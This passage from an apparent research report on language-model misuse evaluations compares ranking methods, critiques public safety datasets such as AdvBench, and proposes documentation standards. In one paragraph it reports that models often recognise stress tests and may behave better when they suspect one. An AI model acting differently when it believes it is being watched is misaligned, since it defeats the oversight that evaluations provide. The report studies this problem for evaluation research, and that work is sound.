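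Some rankings hold up across very different sets. Sheahan and Carroll used a judge model to look for any misaligned behaviour in replies that models from four companies gave to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Replies to WildChat's everyday prompts might reveal a tendency that also matters when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less encouraging explanation, that ordinary failures such as poor handling of uncertainty drive both scores.

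Results can also differ from real use because models can often recognise a stress test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real users. It classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, weighting the prompts won't correct the result. Models can suspect a test even when the tasks are real. In the simulation of Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

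Both approaches are useful for finding new kinds of misuse. Experts can look for dangers that nobody has yet tried to cause, but they only test what they think of. A team writing tests would be unlikely to think of calculator hacking, which turned up in ordinary conversations.

### What public safety sets contain

Most public safety sets can't support forecasts because their prompts don't come from real use. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open datasets published up to December 2024. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the sets released since 2023, about a fifth consisted entirely of prompts generated by language models. Very few sets contained natural conversations between users and models, and 78.5% were only in English.

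Researchers wrote the prompts rather than sampling them from a population or collecting them from users, so the prompts have no submission probabilities to estimate. An evaluator could reweight the subjects to match real traffic, but the prompts within each subject would still be those the researchers thought of.

Many of the sets also overlap. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their content from older datasets. If a model does well on several of these, the results may partly repeat one another.

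Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. They found that the prompts often state a criminal purpose outright, in words that few people with such a purpose would use. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-duplicates of another prompt in the set, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-duplicates, so the set amounts to far fewer than 520 independent tests.

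Golchin and Wetter conclude that these sets make models look much safer than they are against less blatant requests. They base their description of real attackers on earlier research rather than on a sample of attempts, so they have not measured how often real misuse is as blatant as the requests in these sets.

### What the documentation should state

Other people can check a set's forecasts only if its builders publish enough detail. Williams and colleagues list their sampling dates, exclusions, categories, scoring rule and every change to their forecasts. Readers can therefore see that the first forecasts for GPT-5.4 scored slightly worse than the no-change forecast, that the revised ones appeared slightly better, and that this advantage disappeared when the team corrected a mistyped rate. The documentation of a misuse evaluation set should state:

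- the target population, the dates it covers, and whether the set counts items, views, messages or users;
- who could submit items, what prompted them to do so, and which people or kinds of content the collection could not reach;
- how many items the builders removed at each step and why, including duplicates and items that labellers could not decide on;
- how many separate contributors the items came from, and which items came from older datasets;
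- how the builders defined and assigned labels, including the version of any model that helped and its error rates on a random sample;
- the known sampling probabilities, or the assumed range for the selection ratio and the evidence behind it;
- whether the set is meant to estimate rates, rank systems or find weaknesses, and whether any system's past failures influenced the choice of items;
- any forecast made from the set, with its date, the period and traffic it applies to, the scoring rule, and all later corrections.
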